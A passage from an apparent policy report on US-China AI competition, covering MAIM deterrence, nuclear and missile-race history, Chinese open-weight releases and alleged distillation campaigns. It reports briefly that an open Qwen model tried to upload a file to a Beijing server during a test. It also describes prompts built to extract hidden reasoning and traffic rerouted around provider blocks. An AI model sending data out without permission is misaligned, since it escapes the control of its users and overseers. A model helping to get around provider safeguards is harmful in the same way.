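Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect a state to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state might begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centers. If each side expects this response, neither should try to race ahead alone.

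Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully autonomous AI research is the activity most worth deterring, because it could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They note that large data centers are hard to hide or put underground, and that most AI developers have weak security. They also doubt that a country far behind would simply give up. They suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

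Critics have raised several objections:

- **The threat may not deter.** Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues point out that a state that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. If sabotage might fail, the state does better by continuing.
- **Rivals may not see the danger in time.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.
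- **Nobody has defined the limit.** MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds the proposed red lines unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could really deny a rival progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, considers the threats destabilizing and prefers mutual restraint and resilience.
- **Better defenses could make it more dangerous.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain.

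Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines, and that most projections have autonomous research taking months to years to reach superintelligence. Defending its data centers against sabotage would also leave a state less to spend on research, so the threat alone could slow it down. They think any race to superintelligence risks dangerous escalation, and that MAIM would make this risk easier to manage.

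The size of the American lead strengthens MIRI's doubt about sabotage. Colossus 2, the largest site, has only about 4 percent of the compute that Pilz and Khan's figures imply for the United States at the end of 2026. Destroying it would still leave the United States with more than 10 times China's compute. To reach parity from a ratio of 11 to 1, China would have to disable 91 percent of American compute. China could more plausibly interrupt one training run, but the developer might restart it at another site.

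These objections weaken the case for MAIM as a way to keep the peace more than they weaken its prediction that a frightened rival might attack. MIRI accepts that states will not remain passive. Even an attack that fails to close the gap can start a wider conflict.

### Size, trend and belief

A "wider gap" can mean a larger lead, a lead that is growing, or one side's belief in either. The theories respond to different ones:

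| Theory | What matters | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, known capabilities | Size of the lead, which everyone knows | Safer |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private capabilities | Each side's own capability | A weaker follower takes more risk |
| Stafford and colleagues | Enmity and the follower's chance of winning | Riskier while the follower can still win, safer once it cannot |
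| Preventive war | Expected change in power | Riskier if the follower expects a large, rapid loss |
| MAIM | Belief that a rival is close to dominance | Riskier if the follower thinks dominance is near |

Measures of the gap can move in different directions at once. A Chinese official who looks at user ratings might conclude that China has almost caught up, while one who looks at chip forecasts might conclude that it has only a few years left to compete. The second official has much more reason to take risks now.

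Neither government can see the other's position clearly. American officials do not know how many chips China has smuggled or rented, and Chinese officials cannot test models that American companies have not released. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same volume as Fearon and Mueller, considers this ambiguity the main danger and argues that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. The results on secrecy suggest that transparency has a further problem. Although accurate compute figures might persuade China that it is too far behind to race, publishing accurate model results might persuade both countries that they could win by being slightly less cautious.

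## What earlier weapons races show about wide gaps

In the 1940s and again around 1960, the United States rushed to build a weapon because it feared that a rival was ahead, and the rival turned out to be far behind. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl draw a warning for AI policy from both cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). The records also show what American officials did once they learned how large their lead was, so these cases are a rough test of whether a wide gap calms the leading country. The Soviet Union's behavior in the 1960s is a similar test for the country behind.

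### The German bomb

Scientists in Germany first split uranium in 1938, and many Allied physicists thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead in building an atomic bomb, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (2015), Compton had seen no intelligence on the German program and assumed that the Germans knew everything the Americans knew.

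That same month Germany decided against a crash program. Its physicists and its armaments chief, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war.

The Allies found this out gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were making no real progress toward a bomb, because its agents could easily follow Germany's leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. Leslie Groves, the general running the American project, replied in January 1944 that this "indirect and negative evidence" was not enough to rule out a German bomb. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was speaking of the race with Germany in the past tense to members of Congress. In November, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit went through papers seized at the University of Strasbourg, including letters involving Heisenberg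 (HistoryNet), and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when Allied troops had captured the German scientists and their materials.

The American project went on at full speed. According to Wellerstein, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory after it became clear that there was no race. By then the bomb had another purpose, since Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed on September 18, 1944, two months before Goudsmit's finding, that they might use it against Japan.

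This is weak evidence about what a leader would do in peacetime, because the United States was still at war, had already built most of the factories, and hoped the bomb would help end the fighting. But the case shows that a program begun out of fear of a rival can continue for other reasons after the fear has gone.

The American lead did not discourage the Soviet Union either. Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Belfield and Ruhl argue that it could not have done so as quickly without stealing secrets from the American project. They accept that the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany, but say that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project and delayed nuclear weapons.

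### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could destroy American bombers on the ground with little warning. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief, and an official history released by the Department of Defense describes how Premier Nikita Khrushchev's public statements added to Americans' fear. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960.

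The State Department has since published the American intelligence agencies' secret joint estimates. In February 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Six months later, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they acknowledged that they had too little direct evidence to judge the pace of the Soviet program and could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test ranges. Their forecasts rested partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want, which they disagreed about.

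| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 | Air Force figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 50–200 | 200–700 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | – | – |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | 250 |
| October 1963 | – | 105–120 (in October) | – |

(The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).)

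Estimates of the number of Soviet ICBMs fell sharply during 1961, largely because of satellite photographs. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where they most expected to find ICBMs, and many suspected sites had turned out to have none. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), implied that the February 1960 forecast was 6 to 20 times too high.

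Even the new figure may have been too high. In 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, but in October 1963, in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, they concluded that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM at only four launchers. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former government adviser on nuclear war, who wrote that the 1961 estimate was "exactly four" ICBMs. He misreported the estimate, but his number was probably close to the truth.

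The errors followed each service's interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that his colleagues were ignoring negative evidence, the kind Groves had disregarded in 1944. The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented in September 1961, when he put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers.

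The United States kept expanding its missile force after learning that it was not behind the Soviets. Eisenhower's last plan, made while the missile gap still seemed possible, called for 540 Minuteman ICBMs by mid-1964 and 19 submarines carrying Polaris missiles, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*. In September 1961, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed 600 Minutemen by mid-1964 and 1,000 by mid-1967, along with enough Polaris missiles for 41 submarines (*Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*). The number of American ICBMs and submarine missiles would rise from 122 to 1,887 in six years. McNamara estimated at the time that the Soviets had only 25 to 50 operational ICBM launchers.

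Some of Kennedy's staff thought the lower Soviet count should have reduced the planned American force, since a smaller Soviet force meant fewer targets. Carl Kaysen, deputy to the national security adviser, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and his colleagues considered the planned numbers "at least twice too high." Kaysen thought they stayed high partly because of what Kennedy had said in the campaign and partly because the Air Force wanted many more.

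The lead may still have had some calming effect. The Air Force and Navy had asked for 3,569 missiles by 1967, nearly twice as many as McNamara proposed. *FY 1963 Defense Budget Issues*, a November 1961 memorandum to Kennedy, argued that the new intelligence made even McNamara's forces look larger than necessary. It also said they might provoke a Soviet buildup, and suggested publicly stressing that American purchases were slowing. But McNamara's main argument against the larger request was that the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets, which would have been a good argument even with a smaller lead.

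Superiority also made an attack easier to contemplate. The American Prospect (1994) published notes from a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise attack. Some of them apparently believed that the United States would have enough missile superiority in late 1963 for a successful first strike. During the Berlin crisis that summer, Kaysen and a Pentagon official, Harry Rowen, sketched a limited first strike on Soviet missile and bomber bases. It looked possible partly because the Soviets had few ICBM sites. Kaysen said that neither man favored carrying it out and that they wanted an alternative to the existing war plan of firing nearly everything at once. McNamara rejected building a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union, because it would almost certainly not work and the Soviets would probably find it "intolerable."

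### Cuba and the Soviet buildup

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. The following May, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He planned 24 launchers for medium-range missiles and 16 for longer-range ones. An American spy plane photographed the sites in October 1962. After a two-week crisis, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

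One explanation is that Khrushchev was trying to narrow the missile gap cheaply. The Soviets had few ICBMs, but by the September 1961 estimate they had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Soviet territory. The 40 launchers planned for Cuba outnumbered all the ICBM launchers that American agencies had attributed to the Soviet Union the previous September. The Soviet ICBM program was also in trouble. According to the October 1963 estimate, deployment had stopped during the summer and fall of 1962, probably for technical reasons. The halt came too late to have caused Khrushchev's decision, but the problems may already have been apparent in May.

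Khrushchev said he put missiles in Cuba mainly to protect it. The United States had backed a failed invasion in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. The American promise not to invade fits this explanation, and so do the roughly 40,000 Soviet troops sent to the island. But troops and short-range weapons could have deterred an invasion without missiles that could hit Washington. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. He may also have wanted leverage over Berlin, or wanted the Americans to feel as threatened as he did by their missiles in Turkey.

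Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered, and Khrushchev may have had all of them. The threat to Cuba helps explain why he acted there, but the missile gap better explains why he sent nuclear missiles. If he had already had several hundred ICBMs at home, he would have had much less reason to take such a risk. The case is fairly good evidence that a country far behind may take large risks, particularly after its rival has exposed its weakness.

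For a while after the crisis, the Soviet Union seemed to accept being behind. In March 1963, American agencies saw no sign that it was trying to match American numbers, though they expected it to compensate in other ways (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, 1963). In October, they judged a crash program unlikely and forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969.

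This time analysts underestimated the Soviet buildup. By December 1966 the Soviets were deploying protected ICBMs faster than the previous year's forecast, according to the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). A declassified intelligence paper on The Black Vault puts the Soviet force in October 1972 at 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 launchers on submarines. The American force had leveled off at about 1,700 in 1967, so the Soviets kept building for years after the leader stopped. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* concludes that analysts had failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers.

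The American buildup did not necessarily cause the Soviet one. In *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, David Trachtenberg (2020) cites research from the 1970s by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who found that the United States had not instigated the arms race. An essay in War on the Rocks also criticizes the idea that each side simply reacts to the other. The timing partly supports them. American agencies thought the Soviets had begun urgent work on a second generation of ICBMs around 1958 and already wanted several hundred, well before McNamara's plan. The American lead does more to explain why the Soviets later decided that several hundred were not enough than why their buildup began.

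### How far the cases apply to AI

Belfield and Ruhl think AI is especially prone to races based on mistaken beliefs because software is harder to verify than missiles. They cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev did much the same with missiles. Belfield and Ruhl wrote in July 2022, before the main export controls, and dismissed some of the warnings in Washington at the time about an "AI gap" with China.

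Analysts now seem unlikely to misjudge compute as badly as American agencies misjudged the missile gap in 1960, when they were wrong about which country was ahead. Even the highest estimate of chip smuggling leaves the United States with about five times as much installed compute as China, and analysts can photograph data centers, much as satellites photographed missile sites. The gap between models is easier to misjudge, as the conflicting estimates of Kimi K3's lag showed. People with a stake in the estimates also influence them, as the Air Force did in 1960 and Nvidia has done more recently.

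Belfield and Ruhl recommend gathering better intelligence and interpreting it soberly. That would help, but their examples suggest it may not be enough. Groves had the British assessment more than a year before the first atomic test, and McNamara knew roughly how large the Soviet force was when he proposed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

AI also differs from these weapons in that companies, not government officials, decide how much to build. Kennedy and McNamara could choose the number of missiles, but companies buy AI chips to serve customers and to compete with one another. They would probably keep buying chips even if China stopped developing AI, so continued American investment is much weaker evidence of fear than an order for more missiles was.

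There was also a point, which McNamara's analysts called "the flat of the curve," beyond which more missiles added little. A country with far fewer missiles than its rival could still deter an attack if enough of them would survive it. Nobody has found a similar point for compute. Extra chips can still run more AI workers, and a country with a tenth of its rival's compute has no obvious equivalent of a missile hidden in a submarine. That makes it harder for either country to decide it has enough compute.

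A stolen AI model can be put to use much faster than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium before it could test one. A stolen model can run as soon as the thief loads it onto suitable chips, although the thief's supply of chips limits the number of copies. A rushed American project could therefore help China sooner than the Manhattan Project helped Stalin. The option of theft could also make a gamble like the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba less attractive, since stealing a model would be a cheaper and safer way to catch up.

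Finally, an ICBM launcher has only one use, so a photograph of a field with no launchers in it was reassuring in 1961. A data center may be training a model for cyberattacks or recommending videos, and its cooling towers look the same either way, so China could count every American chip correctly and still not know how many threatened it.

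## What China has done while behind in compute

The Soviet Union responded to its shortage of missiles by taking the risk of placing some in Cuba, and then by building more over many years. China has been under American export controls for four years, long enough to check whether being behind in compute has made it race harder and spread powerful AI more widely.

The controls began in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes a panic in China's technology industry when the two coincided. Much of what Chinese companies did next could therefore be a response to either. The gap has also widened recently, from about 6 to 1 in 2025 by Heim's count to about 11 to 1 at the end of 2026 by Pilz and Khan's. Anything already common in China by early 2025 may be a response to the chip shortage but can't be a response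 to that widening.

### How openly Chinese companies release their models

Several Chinese developers, unlike the leading American ones, let anyone download their best models. DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have open weights. In early November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its new flagship, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Alibaba has been less consistent about openness. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model at the time. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company kept its next flagship closed at its launch on November 16. This was a return to Alibaba's earlier practice, since Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the Max line with open weights, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).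 Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models.

Chinese open models have spread widely. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, recorded more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated software can download the same model many times.

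Most of those downloads were probably of small models, because the largest are hard to run. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up about 2,400 gigabytes if each one fills a byte. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least:

2,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 17 chips

That means three servers with eight chips each, which would cost about $2.5 million at recent unofficial prices in China. Many companies and governments could run such a model once it is published, but few individuals could without renting the hardware.

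### Why they release them

Alibaba and MiniMax announced in August that they would open-source new models to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Xinhua, the state news agency, makes a broader claim in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), presenting open models as a way to close a global "intelligence gap" for poorer countries.

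*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists more self-interested motives for releasing open models. They attract investors and skilled staff, and people who build on them may buy Chinese cloud services. A company with too few chips also struggles to serve users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies' data centers serve some of those users.

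Scarce compute can't be the whole reason Chinese companies publish their models, since Google and Meta have plenty of compute and also publish models. Meta released one called Muse Glimmer with open weights on August 10, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Google keeps its strongest Gemini models closed, while Chinese companies publish their best. One likely reason is that their models are behind. Customers will pay less for a second-best model, so its developer gives up less revenue by publishing it. That would be true even if the developer had all the chips it wanted.

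The timing also suggests a commercial motive. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, some Chinese companies that had kept their models closed began to publish them, according to Hugging Face. They had already been under export controls for more than two years, but the evidence that giving a model away could make a company famous was new.

Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models, gives scarcity a larger role. It argues that sharing saves compute, because a developer can start from an existing model and only has to do the further training. DeepSeek spent less than $300,000 on the further training that turned its V3 model into R1. The saving explains why Chinese developers use each other's models, but not why any one of them publishes its own, since a company could save the same compute by using its rivals' models and keeping its own closed.

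Alibaba's decision in November fits the scarcity explanation better. Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters for each token, down from 95 billion in Qwen3.8-Max, and needs 24 to 35 percent fewer tokens per task on Alibaba's own test. Multiplying the two savings gives a rough estimate of the compute it needs for each task, relative to the older model:

With 24 percent fewer tokens: (71 ÷ 95) × 0.76 ≈ 0.57

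With 35 percent fewer tokens: (71 ÷ 95) × 0.65 ≈ 0.49

The same chips can therefore do nearly twice as many tasks, which makes it easier for Alibaba to serve customers itself. Moonshot, a start-up without Alibaba's cloud business, still publishes its flagship model. But Alibaba's decision is only one case, and the company may simply have thought it could charge more for the new model.

Government policy seems to permit open releases more than it causes them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", a phrase that Webster traces to the government's 2017 AI plan. He also called for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and security, although it could stop the releases whenever it wanted.

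Chinese companies commonly released their models openly before the compute gap recently widened, and they would probably continue to do so without a gap, at least while their models trailed American ones. With more chips, though, they could sell more access themselves and would have more reason to keep their best models closed. The chip shortage therefore probably adds somewhat to proliferation, but commercial strategy explains more of it.

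There is less evidence on whether being behind makes Chinese developers careless. Alibaba told customers that it had removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's skill at cyberattacks and had added training against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. But according to Stan, the Canadian developer Cohere reported in October that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Precautions built into an open model also protect less, because anyone with the weights can try to undo them with further training.

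### Distillation

Distillation, unlike open release, lets a Chinese developer directly use the results of American compute by training its own model on a stronger American model's answers.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about training Chinese models on the output of US models. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers with little compute because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

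On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies said the companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had done this on an "industrial scale."

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies allegedly opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through resellers that removed identifying information. Some of the alleged prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer, to recover reasoning that the provider had hidden. If a provider blocked one route, the traffic reportedly moved automatically to another.

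The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They were more cautious about the government's role, alleging that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness." They recommended that American companies quietly give altered answers to suspected distillers. That would be a mild form of sabotage and would also mislead any customer a company wrongly suspected.

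In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 16 billion tokens, while pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, uses trillions. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could supply much of the data for the later training that teaches a model to reason, write programs and follow instructions. According to Caixin Global's summary of the agencies' allegations, Moonshot used the data this way.

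Distillation also makes DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.576 million for the cost of training V3 misleading. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* shows that the figure comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The American agencies object that it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If they are right, people who used the figure to judge how little compute China needs left out some of the American compute that went into the model.

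#### China's defense

In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne.

The public replies were more combative. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (July 27, 2026), pointing to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. This argument has some force for Kimi K3, which came out only weeks after Fable 5, one of the Anthropic models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. But later-stage training can be quick, and the American agencies allege that Moonshot had been collecting answers from Claude and GPT since mid-2025.

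China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the September accusations a day later in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It accused Washington of trying to preserve a "monopoly on computing power" and of double standards, saying that American companies distill Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers do build on Chinese work. However, Chinese companies invite this by publishing their weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

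#### How much of the catch-up it explains

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither the official nor these two people offered a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

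Chinese developers have clearly made advances of their own. In early 2024, before the alleged campaigns began, DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a way to train models by trial and error with less compute. According to Hugging Face, an OpenAI research leader later credited it with speeding up reinforcement learning research at most American labs. Copying and distillation could still plausibly make up a four- or fivefold shortfall in training compute, so the American view isn't absurd, but the evidence better supports distillation as a large contributor than as the main one.

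A better test would be to see what happens if American companies stop the extraction. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios predicted in April that models built this way would hold up less well as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The gap on Artificial Analysis's index grew from 12 to 18 points late this year, but new American models could explain that, and nobody has shown that the extraction has stopped.

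Distillation also began before the compute gap recently widened. In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI, according to Just Security. Meta, which is not short of compute, also used distillation throughout the training of Muse Glimmer. As long as American models were better, Chinese companies would probably distill them even if they had as many chips as American companies, but the shortage makes each copied answer more valuable to them.

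Together, distillation and open release can spread abilities that an American company meant to control. If the allegation about Kimi K3 is correct, some of Fable 5's abilities went into a model that anyone could soon download. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that a country behind in AI increases proliferation. But this kind of spread depends directly on the gap between models. The compute gap contributes only to the extent that a shortage of chips keeps Chinese models behind.

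### What the Chinese government is aiming for

Beijing was pushing for domestic chips before the export controls, and Huawei launched its first Ascend chip in 2018. China would probably support its chip industry even without the controls, though many of its AI companies would still prefer Nvidia's chips. The state is also involved in data centers through the telecom companies that share the Wuhu hub with Huawei.

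It is less clear what the government wants this compute for. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in March 2026 that China is not mainly racing toward AGI. His *China is running multiple AI races* describes separate contests to make models efficient, get people to use them, and put AI into robots and other machines. In April he told Congress that limited compute and capital, along with government policy, had helped push Chinese developers in this direction.

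Official targets support his description. The government's August 2025 "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 percent penetration of the economy by 2027. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) find the targets vague but agree that American controls encouraged China to emphasize deployment and cheap open models.

The evidence that constraints caused this emphasis on applications is weaker. American Affairs describes an influential Chinese view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits go to the people who find new uses for it. The article traces the clearest statement of this view to Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, published four years before the main chip controls. A government with a huge manufacturing sector would have good reasons to prefer applications even if its companies had plenty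 of chips.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions, and in July the founder of Z.AI restated that goal in a memo to employees. According to Goujon and colleagues, leading Chinese developers have repeatedly complained that a lack of compute keeps them from competing at the frontier. These complaints suggest that they haven't willingly given up that race. In October, The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three more large companies, from other parts of the technology industry, were developing their own language models. Competition within China could keep its developers racing regardless of what the United States did.

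The Chinese government does not appear to be rushing to build superintelligence. The best evidence is that it has refused most H200 imports. The 600,000 chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would raise China's installed compute by about 18 percent, and a government that expected the next year or two to decide the race would have a strong reason to let them in. Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers. This is a slower form of competition, and it has widened the compute gap in the short run.

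Fear of one American model, Mythos, has had a more visible effect. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, cites two people who described Chinese authorities as deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called for a Chinese equivalent, though 360 sells cybersecurity to the government and so he stands to gain from the alarm. Still, these reactions are consistent with the fear that the racing argument attributes to the country that is behind, although they were prompted by an American model's capabilities rather than the number of American chips.

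In response to such concerns, Chinese officials have considered limiting what the country's AI developers share. At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed letting developers publish basic tools after a simple filing, reviewing more advanced ones for security, and keeping the most sensitive models private or inside China. In early summer, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. The government had not announced such limits when Moonshot published its flagship in November. If it adopts them, race pressure will have reduced proliferation, contrary to the argument.

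### Where the shortage limits the spread of AI

In September 2026, Huawei postponed global sales of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeded what it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). If Huawei had exported a tenth of its expected 2026 output, foreign buyers would have received about 88,000 H100e, slightly more than the estimated capacity of its Horinger site.

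China's limited exports of AI chips depend on the compute gap more clearly than its other behaviors do. Huawei had planned to sell abroad, and probably would if it could make enough chips. The shortage of Chinese exports has only a modest effect on proliferation, because many foreign buyers can get Nvidia chips instead. It matters most for countries and companies that the United States refuses to supply. If China had abundant chips, it could supply them, and could offer chips, models and cloud services together.

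The chip shortage also limits how many foreign users Chinese companies can serve from their own data centers. Releasing a model's weights lets them reach more users, but only where someone else has the hardware to run it. The developer also loses control, because it can cut off a customer who misuses its cloud service but cannot recall a model the customer has downloaded. The shortage may therefore reduce the total use of Chinese AI while moving a larger share of it outside the developers' control.

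Chinese developers can't release abilities their models don't yet have, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks when it came out in July. If scarce compute keeps Chinese models further behind, software companies get more time to fix flaws using closed American models before an equally capable open model appears. A projection by scaling01 puts the lag between Mythos Preview and an open model that matches it at about 11 months. It is uncertain how much of that lag comes from scarce compute, because the lag has not clearly grown along with the compute gap.

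## What the United States has done with its lead

Before the summer of 2026, American companies and officials showed little sign of growing more cautious as their compute advantage widened. Greater caution would be expected if a large lead lets the country in front slow down. Since then, the heads of several American AI companies have called for a slower pace and one company has delayed training a model, while the federal government has mostly tried to extend the lead.

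### The case for extending the lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and curbs distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington does neither, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Huawei and Alibaba win customers abroad with cheaper services.

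Anthropic's argument is partly about safety. It expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a test by CAISI, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but not that a close race is the reason. Anthropic gives no example of an American company that skipped a precaution because a Chinese rival was close.

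Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States had a large advantage in capabilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want a longer lead, to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harms, and they point out that an agreement would require ways to check how each side uses its chips. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on that technology.

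Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in tighter controls, which would weaken its foreign competitors. An opinion article in The Daily Wire accepts most of the specific measures but accuses Anthropic of using export controls to justify wider regulation that would entrench its position. A more important weakness is that nobody slows down in the paper's favorable scenario. In 2028 the lead is still growing and American developers are still releasing much stronger models. The extra time goes into setting rules and fixing software, and the paper does not commit Anthropic to developing its own models more slowly.

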